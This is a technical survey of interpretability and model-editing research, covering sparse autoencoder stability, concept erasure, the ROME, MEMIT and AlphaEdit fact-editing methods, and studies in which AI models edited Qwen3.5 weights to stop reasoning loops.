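An SAE starts training from random weights, and the random seed that generates them affects which features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model. They used the same data in the same order for both and changed only the seed.

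The order of the entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers first paired them with an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

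Many of the unmatched features still made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well, but its closest match in the other SAE was unrelated. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features a model uses. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that often fewer than half of the features persist across seeds, although broader groups of related features may be more stable.

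Disagreement between seeds could mean that one dictionary lacks a feature, or that two dictionaries describe the same part of the activations with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* with 96 SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features and kept only the 64 most active on each token. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement, but their dictionaries were two to eight times as large, and they also required the encoder vectors to match.

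About 52 percent of the features were stable, with a match in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and about 10 percent were unstable, with a match in at most 5 percent. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features.

The unstable features differed from seed to seed, but the subspace they spanned was similar. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions spread over the whole space, and another 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, while features from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. A plane has no preferred pair of axes, so each SAE can learn a different pair. The researchers note that this need not explain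 every unstable feature in a real model.

The subspace that the unstable features span in GPT-2 is also too large to be a useful target for an edit. By the paper's measure of effective dimension, it covers about 60 percent of the residual stream's dimensions, compared with 80 percent for the stable features. Deleting it would destroy much more than the unstable features.

More training data helps only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' setting, the unstable share fell early in training and levelled off at about 8 percent, even with 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. In one common type of SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that strictly matched the reference rose from 2.2 percent to 16.9 and then 28.9 percent.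 Reconstruction was close to the reference even at the smaller sizes, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately long before its individual features settle. More data also did not consistently reduce absorption, and SAEs trained on less data often did better on that test.

Ghosh and colleagues also worked out when two training runs should converge on the same features. One condition is that there is a single best dictionary, ignoring the order of its entries. If several dictionaries are equally good, as in the plane, more data can't determine which one a run will learn.

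Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, SAEs trained with the penalty from *Towards Monosemanticity* were far more stable, with less than 1 percent of their features unstable, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Stability does not prevent absorption, because the preference for few active features that causes it is present in every run.

### Concepts that lie on curves

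Some concepts have no single direction to begin with. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts with a range of values, including days, years, temperatures and colours, in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for each concept lay roughly on a curve or curved surface with few dimensions, which the paper calls a manifold. Moving activations step by step from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" smoothly changed the probabilities of the model's answers, so the curve affects what the model does.

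An SAE could represent such a curve compactly, with a small, fixed group of dictionary features that together span the space the curve lies in. It could also tile the curve, giving each stretch its own feature. Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two that they call dilution, in which many partly redundant features overlap and no small group is enough to represent the curve. In the case of calendar years, most SAEs had some features that responded to a particular last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that responded to a particular decade.

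Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one around the origin, and each has its own dictionary feature. Setting the "Wednesday" feature to zero on a Wednesday text moves the activation to the centre of the circle, which corresponds to no day at all. Projecting out the Wednesday direction also removes part of Tuesday and Thursday, because each is 51 degrees away and has a component of cos 51° ≈ 0.62 along that direction. Turning Wednesday into Thursday requires moving the activation within the plane, which changes two dictionary features at once. Bhalla and colleagues give this as a reason why steering with single dictionary features is often unreliable. Steering can also damage other abilities, and how much depends on how it is done.

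Bhalla and colleagues had more success grouping related dictionary features by their patterns of activity than by their directions. Features for different stretches of a curve can point in quite different directions, so comparing directions does not reveal which ones belong together. Features that each cover a different stretch of a curve hardly ever occur together, while features that jointly span it usually do. A statistical model of these patterns recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. Bhalla and colleagues still regard this as a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

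Whether to edit a direction or a subspace depends on the concept. A yes-or-no property such as "starts with S" can have one direction even if the dictionary splits it across several features, while the days of the week need at least a plane, which is a two-dimensional subspace. Deleting that plane removes every day, so it works for erasing the whole concept but not for changing a single value.

If a concept can be labelled in advance, labels are also a better starting point than the dictionary. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences with the right name. They computed a direction for each name by averaging the activations when that name was the indirect object and subtracting the overall average. These directions allowed precise edits. Some SAEs trained on sentences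 from the task did about as well, but SAEs also tended to split what looks like one concept into many features.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed a test in which researchers steered a model with the one dictionary feature that best predicted a concept. Prompting and fine-tuning both worked better. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most valuable for finding concepts nobody had thought to look for, though they acknowledge newer results in which SAEs do better on known concepts. An engineer could use a dictionary to discover a concept, then collect labelled examples of it and use them to fit the direction or subspace for the edit.

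### Eight hundred ways to make a model write code

In 2024, an experimenter reported finding more than 800 mutually perpendicular steering vectors that each made a small chat model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, answer in computer code. The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. If every vector were a separate copy of a "coding" feature, that one feature would take up about 39 percent of those dimensions.

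The search began with a vector that made the model answer an unrelated request with Python code when added to the stream at layer 8. An optimiser then searched for a second vector, perpendicular to the first, that led to the same activations at layer 16, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. The vectors became less reliable towards the 900th, and most of those after about the 1,030th no longer produced code.

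One possible explanation is that the model has a single coding direction d and each vector contains a little of it. For perpendicular vectors, the squares of their cosine similarities with d sum to at most 1, so if 800 vectors have equal shares, each has a similarity of at most 1/√800 ≈ 0.035. The vectors were about 20 units long, compared with 7 for the original, so each could add at most 0.7 units along d. Shortened to 7 units, each would add at most 0.25, and the ones the experimenter shortened did stop working.

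A further test counts against the simplest form of this explanation. Averaging 20 such vectors keeps their shared part at full strength and shrinks the rest, so the average should work about as well as any one of them. But with the average, the model refused the request as it normally would. It wrote code again when the experimenter scaled the average back up to the length of the individual vectors.

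Another explanation is that the layers in between are nonlinear and can turn very different inputs into nearly the same output. In a follow-up test, the coding vectors led to layer 16 activations that pointed in similar directions, while random vectors did not. The optimiser had selected the coding vectors for this effect, so the result confirms that many different vectors can produce the same downstream effect but doesn't show that the model itself uses them.

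Evidence of copies would have to come from how the model behaves without steering. When it writes code, its layer 8 activations would need to have sizeable components along many of these vectors, and removing some of those components would need to leave the others usable. The experimenter suggested looking for the vectors in ordinary coding activations but did not report doing so. The figure of 800 is the number of inputs that can trigger code, and there could be as few as one copy.

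### Why probe directions do not count copies

The repeated probing in *Null It Out* is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Each round removes one direction for a yes-or-no label, but the number of rounds is not necessarily the number of copies.

The earlier example of a feature stored in two coordinates, worked out in numbers, shows why this fails. Let z be a label with mean 0 and variance 1, which a model writes into two coordinates:

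x₁ = z + n₁ and x₂ = z + n₂

Here n₁ and n₂ are independent noise, also with mean 0 and variance 1. Together, x₁ and x₂ can explain two thirds of the variance of z. If x₂ is deleted, x₁ still explains half, so z remains readable.

Projecting out the direction (1, 1) instead subtracts the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 from both coordinates. The label cancels, leaving (n₁ − n₂)/2 in the first and (n₂ − n₁)/2 in the second. Projecting out one direction therefore removes both copies of the label, and projecting out (1, 1, …, 1) would remove ten copies in ten coordinates.

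With equal noise, the best linear probe gives both coordinates the same weight, so INLP finds (1, 1) and finishes in one round. Now raise the variance of n₂ to 4. The best probe weights each coordinate by the inverse of its noise variance, which gives the direction (4, 1). Projecting that out leaves the combination

x₁ − 4x₂ = −3z + n₁ − 4n₂

which still explains about 12 percent of the variance of z. INLP needs a second round to remove it, and by then it has deleted everything in both coordinates. The model has two copies in both versions, but the number of rounds went from one to two because one copy became noisier.

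*LEACE* avoids the extra round by using one direction to read the label and another to remove it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the general formula, and notes that a yes-or-no label never takes more than one direction. For a single label, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

where μ is the mean of the activations, Σ is their covariance matrix (assumed invertible) and c is the vector of covariances between the activations and the label. The fraction estimates how much of the label's pattern is present, with the same weights as the best linear probe, and the formula subtracts that amount along c.

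In the example with unequal noise, c points along (1, 1) and the estimate is (4x₁ + x₂)/5. Subtracting it from both coordinates leaves (x₁ − x₂)/5 and −4(x₁ − x₂)/5. Since x₁ − x₂ = n₁ − n₂, one step removes the label. INLP takes more steps because it subtracts along the probe's direction, (4, 1), while the model encodes the label along (1, 1).

Among all erasers that apply a fixed linear map and add a constant, this one changes the activations least, measured by average squared change. It still loses some information unrelated to the label, because only one combination of the two noises survives. A variant called Oracle LEACE avoids this loss when the true label of each input is known. In the example, it subtracts z itself from both coordinates and leaves n₁ and n₂ intact.

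Even for linear readers, the guarantee covers only average loss. For a yes-or-no label, the average activation is the same in both groups, so no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, but the groups can still differ in other ways. Suppose a readout is always 0 in group A, while in group B it is −1 two thirds of the time and 2 the rest of the time. Both groups average 0, but a random member of B has a lower value than a random member of A two times out of three. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that measures based on ranking can detect such differences.

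Counting directions can also overstate the number of copies. If a model stores the day of the week once, on a circle, you must erase two directions to stop every linear probe from reading it. The count depends on the noise, the shape of the concept and the erasure method, so it doesn't measure the number of copies. Only ablations can show whether the model uses x₁, x₂ or both.

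## Writing new facts into unused directions of a weight matrix

Engineers can try to add or replace a fact in a model by changing a weight matrix only along directions it hardly uses. AlphaEdit is the best-known method of this kind. It builds on two earlier methods, ROME and MEMIT, which treat the matrix as a memory and calculate how to write a new entry into it.

### A weight matrix as a memory

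An MLP layer has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear step, turns a token's residual stream into neuron activations. The second turns those activations into the vector that the layer adds back to the stream. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the second matrix, W, as a memory. The activations k are the key, and the output v = Wk is the value stored under that key. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject, and the value holds what the model associates with it, such as being in Seattle.

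Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), stores a new value v* under a key k* and disturbs the values of other keys as little as possible. Put the existing keys in the columns of a matrix K and their values in the columns of V. ROME looks for the update Δ that

minimises ‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² subject to (W + Δ)k* = v*

The derivation assumes that W is already the best least-squares fit to the existing pairs. The error then splits into ‖WK − V‖² + ‖ΔK‖², and only the second part depends on Δ. So the task is to make ‖ΔK‖² as small as possible while Δk* = r, where r = v* − Wk* is the change in output that the edit needs. Let C = KKᵀ, which records how heavily the existing keys use each direction. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ for the constraint, the minimum satisfies ΔC = Λk*ᵀ, so Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. Substituting this into Δk* = r gives Λ, and the update is

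Δ = r (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The factor C⁻¹ makes the edit smaller along directions that existing keys use heavily. Suppose C is a 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1, so that existing keys use the first dimension far more than the second. For k* = (1, 1), the update is r(0.01, 1)/1.01. This changes the output for an existing key (1, 0) by only about 0.01r, but changes the output for (0, 1) by about 0.99r. ROME therefore writes mostly into little-used directions, which disrupts the output for any rare key that lies in them.

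Nobody can list all of a model's keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. They computed k* by averaging the keys from 50 short random texts, each followed by the subject's name. They found v* by gradient descent, looking for an output that made the model give the new answer but hardly changed its predictions after "Space Needle is a".

When the subject comes first in a sentence, the model computes the subject's key before it processes the words that specify which fact is needed. Different facts about the Space Needle therefore share nearly the same key, and editing its city can disturb the other facts. The "is a" condition partly protects them. The edits also work in only one direction, so an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris doesn't add it to the landmarks the model lists for Paris.

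### Many edits over several layers

ROME writes one fact at a time, and a long series of these edits severely damages the model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* with 10,000 edits to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. After the ROME edits, the model gave the new answer 21.0 percent of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0 to 0.9 percent. With their own method, MEMIT, it gave the new answer 96.7 percent of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6 percent. The comparison somewhat favours MEMIT, because it wrote all the facts in one batch.

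MEMIT drops the requirement that every new value be exact. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, it has the same goal as ROME but counts errors on new facts as another squared term to minimise. With the new keys in the columns of K₁ and the output changes they need in the columns of R, the update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the estimate of C multiplied by a weight that sets how much old facts count against new ones.

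MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers. For GPT-J, it first finds the change δ that the residual stream needs at layer 8, then edits layers 3 to 8 in order. It assigns a sixth of δ to layer 3, measures what is still missing, and assigns a fifth of that to layer 4, a quarter of the remainder to layer 5, and so on, until layer 8 supplies whatever is left. If every layer delivers its share, each contributes δ/6, and no single matrix has to change much. Because the fact is stored across six layers, removing it later would probably mean editing all six.

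### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers ROME and MEMIT edit. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, then restored the original activations in one place and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. In GPT-2 XL, noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points. Further tests pointed to the middle MLP layers, and they conjectured that any one of these layers could store any fact equally well.

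In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that tracing where GPT-J stores a fact barely helps predict how well an edit at a given layer will work. They used ROME to edit 652 facts the model knew, at nine different layers, and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent.

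These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect, since ROME averaged over 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a known fact, where the choice of layer explained much less of the variation. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Their experiments covered short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

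They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the old fact is gone. If layers 5 and 17 each add 2 to the logit of "Seattle", and an edit at layer 9 adds 10 to the logit of "Paris", the model now answers "Paris", but both contributions to "Seattle" may still be there. This matters little to someone correcting an outdated address but a great deal to someone deleting dangerous knowledge, because anything that later weakens the edit could bring the old answer back.

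### Projecting an edit onto unused directions

ROME and MEMIT allow some damage to old facts. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024; ICLR 2025) tried to avoid it entirely with *AlphaEdit*.

To estimate the keys to preserve, Fang and colleagues run 100,000 randomly chosen facts from Wikipedia through the model and collect the keys as the columns of a matrix K₀. They then find the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are perpendicular directions. Each direction's eigenvalue measures how heavily the sampled keys use it, and is zero if no sampled key has any component in that direction. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is at most 0.01.

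The last step is to build P, the projection onto the unused directions, and to allow only updates of the form ΔP. If the directions really are unused, then PK₀ = 0 and, as with the null-space erasure of concepts, the outputs for all preserved inputs are guaranteed to stay the same. For a batch of edits the update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The term with Kₚ discourages changes to those edits, and I, the identity matrix, comes from a penalty on large updates. For a single edit without either penalty, this reduces to

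Δ = r(Pk)ᵀ / (kᵀPk)

which is ROME's formula with P in place of C⁻¹. ROME gives busy directions a small weight, while AlphaEdit gives them none.

Suppose the preserved keys span the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, so that P keeps only the third coordinate of a vector. The key to edit is k = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Then Pk = (0, 0, 0.8) and kᵀPk = 0.64, which gives

Δ = r(0, 0, 0.8)/0.64 = r(0, 0, 1.25)

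The output for k changes by 1.25 × 0.8 × r = r, as intended. Preserved keys such as (1, 0, 0) or (2, −3, 0) have a third coordinate of 0, so their outputs don't change. Without the projection, the smallest update that changes the output for k by r is r(0.6, 0, 0.8), which also changes the output for (1, 0, 0) by 0.6r.

The method fails when the edited key is a linear combination of the preserved keys. For k = (0.6, 0.8, 0), Pk is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. A different formula wouldn't help, because k is 0.6 times the first axis plus 0.8 times the second, so fixing the outputs for those two axes also fixes the output for k.

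Problems also arise when k has only a small component in the unused direction. If k has length one and a third coordinate of 0.01, the update becomes r(0, 0, 100), and the output for a key outside the preserved set with a third coordinate of 0.1 changes by 10r. The penalty on large updates prevents this, but then the output for k changes by less than r. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes this weakness for keys that have a large component in the busy directions.

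Unused directions can also run out. The example has only one, the third axis, and a second key to edit, (0, 0.6, 0.8), has the same third coordinate as the first. Any projected update changes the outputs for both keys by the same amount, so it can't exactly store a different change for each.

### Results after thousands of edits

The standard test is CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts for a model to learn. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. When edited with AlphaEdit, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in 98.9 percent of cases, compared with 65.7 percent when edited with MEMIT. The AlphaEdit model still matched the original on six tests of general ability after 3,000 edits.

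AlphaEdit preserved related facts less well. CounterFact includes questions about similar subjects, such as Marseille after an edit to Paris, whose answers should not change. Llama 3 8B preferred the right answer on 89.5 percent of these questions before editing, 67.9 percent after 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, and 51.6 percent after editing with MEMIT. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reported almost the same result for AlphaEdit, 69.0 percent. The changed answers mean that some keys in these questions had components in the directions AlphaEdit treated as unused.

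Longer runs of edits end in collapse, when the model stops giving sensible answers to anything. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already shown this with the older methods ROME and MEMIT. As GPT-J was edited one fact at a time, its performance on neighbouring facts declined steadily, and a sudden breakdown followed. With AlphaEdit, Suresh and Hariharan found stable performance up to 3,000 edits and degradation after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also lowered scores on reading and common-sense tests and weakened refusals on a safety test.

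*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026), which shares its name with the method it presents, used a harder setting, with one fact per edit and a stricter measure under which an edit succeeds only if the new answer is the model's most probable one. The figures are percentages of successful CounterFact edits.

| Model | Number of edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 300 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 96.8 |
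| Llama 3 8B | 5,000 | 87.1 | 0 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 73.2 |
| GPT-J | 300 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |

MEMIT outlasted AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B even though MEMIT has no projection, but the order was reversed on GPT-J, so the number of edits a model can take depends on the model as well as the method. It also depends on the facts being edited. With questions from another collection, zsRE, AlphaEdit still had 84.2 percent success on Llama 3 8B after 5,000 edits, but *MEMOIR* (2025) reports a score of 2 percent after 7,000. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) measured language understanding over 20,877 CounterFact edits, and AlphaEdit's scores dropped to near zero within roughly the first 4,000.

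A model that collapses loses its general ability along with the edits. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B scored about 60 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after a few hundred successful edits, but 10 once it had collapsed. With BetaEdit, it still scored 57.4 after 10,000 edits.

One cause is interference between edits, because overlapping updates can disturb earlier ones, and the total change to the weights grows. Liu and colleagues prove that taking earlier keys into account keeps the total change smaller, provided that the edits don't counteract one another. In practice, after 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the success rate was 95.6 percent with this protection and zero without it. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) also reports that editors that ignore earlier edits badly damage language understanding within a few hundred edits.

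The protection works poorly when edits share a key. Liu and colleagues moved the edits from the subject's last token to the prompt's last token, which is often a common word such as "is". Success on Llama 3 8B was only 54.7 percent after 300 edits, and the model had collapsed by 2,000 edits. They expect similar problems when several edits concern the same subject. CounterFact and zsRE hardly test this case because each edit has its own subject.

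### Directions that only look unused

AlphaEdit's guarantee fails even for the 100,000 facts it samples. Liu and colleagues note that K₀K₀ᵀ usually has no zero eigenvalues, so the sampled keys use every direction at least a little. AlphaEdit treats the least-used directions, those below its cutoff, as empty, so each edit leaks into the preserved facts. In the three-dimensional example, if a preserved key were (1, 0, 0.05) instead of (1, 0, 0), its output would change by 1.25 × 0.05 × r, or about 6 percent of the intended edit. A change of this size may be harmless after one edit, but not after thousands. Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's leakage grew over 2,000 edits and was often larger than MEMIT's.

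If the projection leaks, something else must account for AlphaEdit's good results at moderate scale. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the explanation in Llama 3 8B, where only a few dozen directions exceed the cutoff, so P is close to the identity matrix and blocks almost nothing. Removing P had little effect on the new facts or related ones, but changing the strength of the penalty on large updates had a large effect, and the edits failed when the penalty was very weak.

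Fang and colleagues reported that adding the projection to three other editing methods improved their performance by 28 percent on average. Both findings can be true, since the other methods control the size of their updates differently. But Yang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit more directly, and their results suggest that most of the protection comes from keeping edits small.

A stricter cutoff doesn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues made P block more directions, related facts were better preserved, but the edits succeeded less often and carried over less well to rephrased questions. The blocked directions evidently held information needed for both old and new facts, much as features can share capacity.

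Edits may also disrupt how the model handles text outside the sample, especially text that involves rare features. A random sample of 100,000 keys has about a 90 percent chance of missing a feature that appears in one key out of a million. If the sample catches the feature once, that adds only 1/100,000 of the feature's squared strength to the average use of its direction, which can easily leave the direction below the cutoff. AlphaEdit's sample also consists of facts from Wikipedia, so it doesn't represent everything a model does. Computer code, other languages and requests that the model should refuse may depend on directions that such sentences barely use. The weaker refusals that Suresh and Hariharan observed fit this explanation, although general damage to the model could also have caused them.

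Newer methods reduce the leakage but still rely on samples. BetaEdit restores MEMIT's penalty on changes to the preserved keys and recomputes the unused directions every 1,000 edits to exclude those taken by earlier edits. On Llama 3 8B, removing either part led to collapse by 5,000 CounterFact edits. FisherEdit drops the projection and penalises changes to each weight according to how sensitive the model's loss is to that weight. On Llama 3 8B, it kept 75.7 percent of related answers right, compared with 73.3 percent for AlphaEdit, and the two methods were almost equally successful at making the edits. Yang and colleagues estimated the sensitivity from 1,000 MMLU questions, so a weight that matters only for other kinds of text can still look safe to change.

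## Two different weight edits that stop the same reasoning loops

ROME writes a fact under the key for its subject. A behavior that affects almost every answer has no such key, so an engineer has to search for a place to edit, and there may be many suitable places. In November 2026, researchers stopped the same behavior in one small model by editing at least four different parts of it.

### A model that rarely finishes thinking

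Qwen3.5-0.8B is a language model with 873 million weights from Alibaba's Qwen team. In its thinking mode, it is supposed to write out its reasoning, then a marker that ends the reasoning, and then the answer. It rarely reaches the marker. Most responses loop on phrases like "Wait, let me reconsider" until they reach the length limit.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The model scored 6.7 percent, and 93.3 percent of its answers reached the limit. Every answer that finished was correct. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) measured 41.0 percent for the same model with thinking switched off. The low score in thinking mode is therefore due much more to a failure to stop than to a lack of mathematical ability.

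### GPT-6 Astra's edit

On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT published a blog post called *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. Weight-space programming is their name for having a general-purpose language model read and rewrite another network's weights directly, without the gradients used in ordinary training. In one experiment, they asked GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics. Astra could inspect and change Qwen's weights in a Python session, but was limited to 50 forward passes, each on a batch of practice problems. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business outlet Инк.

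Astra changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016 percent of the total. According to figures Kundu lists from the post, the MATH-500 score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent, and the share of answers that reached the limit fell from 93 to 33.1 percent. Scores also rose from 13.8 to 67.1 percent on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and from 21.0 to 62.3 percent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Sessions with 10 and 25 passes scored only 12.3 and 14.1 percent on MATH-500.

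All the changed weights are in the MLP output matrices of layers 15 and 19, the kind of matrix that ROME treats as a memory. In each layer, Astra changed what 64 neurons write into the residual stream. Syed compared the edited model with the original and found that the change follows a simple rule:

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

Here W holds the output weights of the 64 neurons, and u is a unit vector. The edit subtracts six times the component of W along u, whereas an ordinary ablation would subtract it once. That component becomes uᵀW − 6uᵀW = −5uᵀW, and everything perpendicular to u stays the same. For example, if u is (1, 0), a neuron that used to write (1, 2) now writes (−5, 2).

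This reversal makes the 64 neurons counteract whatever the rest of the model writes along u. On looping text, the edit reduced the cosine similarity between the residual stream and u at layer 15 from 0.214 to 0.065. Since the similarity stayed above zero, other components were probably still writing along u, and the edit cancelled most of their contribution.

### What the replications confirm

Takehi and colleagues also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that seldom loops. Its MATH-500 score was 6.8 percent before editing and between 7.0 and 7.7 percent after four separate attempts. Astra could stop loops that lowered a model's score, but it could not make a model that seldom looped noticeably better at mathematics.

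Kundu repeated both experiments with a different editor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Gemma again did not improve. Qwen3.5-0.8B reached 51.4 percent on MATH-500 after 10 passes and 58.1 percent after 50. Claude's edits acted on the model's output instead of a direction in the middle layers. The 50-pass edit multiplied all the logits by 0.68, lowered the logits of "Wait" further, and raised the logit of the marker that ends the thinking.

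Shrinking all the logits has the same effect as raising the temperature, which is the number a model divides its logits by before turning them into probabilities. A higher temperature makes the choice of tokens more random, which breaks up exact repetition. When Kundu tested the shrinking without the rest of the edit, the score rose to only 20.9 percent. The changes to particular tokens accounted for most of the remaining gain.

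Kundu's replication also measured looping separately from reaching the limit. After the 50-pass edit, the share of answers that ended in a loop fell from 89.7 percent to 7.1 percent, but 32.7 percent still reached the limit. Most of the answers that reached it contained long reasoning that did not repeat. The share of answers that reach the limit is therefore a poor measure of how much looping remains after an edit.

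In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute reproduced other parts of the MIT post, in which Astra wrote and read small game-playing networks. For the Qwen edit, they relied on other people's analyses and concluded that the gain came from stopping the loops and shrank sharply under other sampling settings. They also pointed out that most conditions in the post had only one run.

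The result varies from search to search. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra search for edits 16 times, on two sizes of Qwen3.5 and seven kinds of task. In six searches, Astra kept the original weights because no candidate edit performed well enough. The larger model, with 9 billion parameters, already scored 97.7 percent on MATH-500, and the best candidate scored slightly lower.

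Three of the searches had the same goal as the MIT experiment, but all three ended in layer 23, the last layer, instead of layers 15 and 19. One changed 1,023 weights in a single column of the MLP output matrix and gained 29.45 points on MATH-500. Another changed about a million weights and gained 5 points, and the third changed nearly two million and gained 27.3. The searches did not all end in the same place, even though the editor, model and problem were the same.

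### A baseline from ordinary training

Neither of the Astra studies compared its edits with ordinary gradient training of equally few weights. Syed made that comparison, training only on the model's own answers. With thinking switched off, the model answered each of 7,498 training problems several times. Syed kept 7,111 correct answers and rewrote each as thinking, followed by the end marker and the final answer.

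Syed then measured how strongly each weight in the model's projection matrices affected the loss on this text, and trained only the weights with the largest total gradients. As a control, Syed trained the same number of weights at random positions. Training took 2 to 9 minutes on one GPU. The table gives MATH-500 scores in percent, with thinking on and a limit of 4,096 tokens.

| Weights trained | Largest gradients | Random positions |
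|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39.0 | not tested |
| 1,398 | 42.9 | 16.3 |
| 139,750 | 45.5 | 43.4 |

The unedited model scored 15.4 percent but finished only one or two of the 500 answers. The scoring must therefore also have counted correct answers inside unfinished thinking, so these scores are not comparable with Kundu's.

Whether an edit of 1,398 weights works depends on which weights are changed. In an edit of 139,750 weights, about as many as Astra changed, random positions work almost as well as chosen ones, as long as training can set the values. The success of such a large edit is therefore weak evidence about where the loops come from. However, Astra's edit has much less freedom than its number of weights suggests, because one direction and one multiplier determine how all the chosen weights change.

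The trained edits did not add much mathematical ability. At 4,096 tokens, they made the model perform about as well with thinking on as with thinking off. Training 1,398 weights on fifty examples was enough to reach about 40 percent. The largest edit raised the GSM8K score from 13.6 to 56.1 percent with thinking on, but it did not help with code. With thinking off, the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 34.1 to 29.3 percent, which could be chance or a side effect of the edit.

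### An edit that works as a fixed vector

Of the 1,398 weights, 888 lie in four columns in layers 0, 1 and 2. These layers use linear attention, a variant of attention that takes less compute, and each column determines what one channel of the attention output adds to the residual stream. The four channels are unusual because their values hardly change from token to token. The one in layer 2 has a mean of −2.688 and a standard deviation of 0.067, so the magnitude of its mean is 40 times its standard deviation. For the median channel in that layer, the ratio is 0.15.

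Suppose a channel has the value a on some token, and training changes its column by Δ. The layer's output then changes by aΔ. If a is always close to its average μ, the output always changes by nearly the same vector, μΔ. When training edits several such channels in layer L, their vectors add up to

b_L = Σ_c μ_c Δ_c

where c runs over the edited channels. In layer 2, a column change of length 0.1 would add a vector of length 0.27 to every token, with a variation of only about 2.5 percent.

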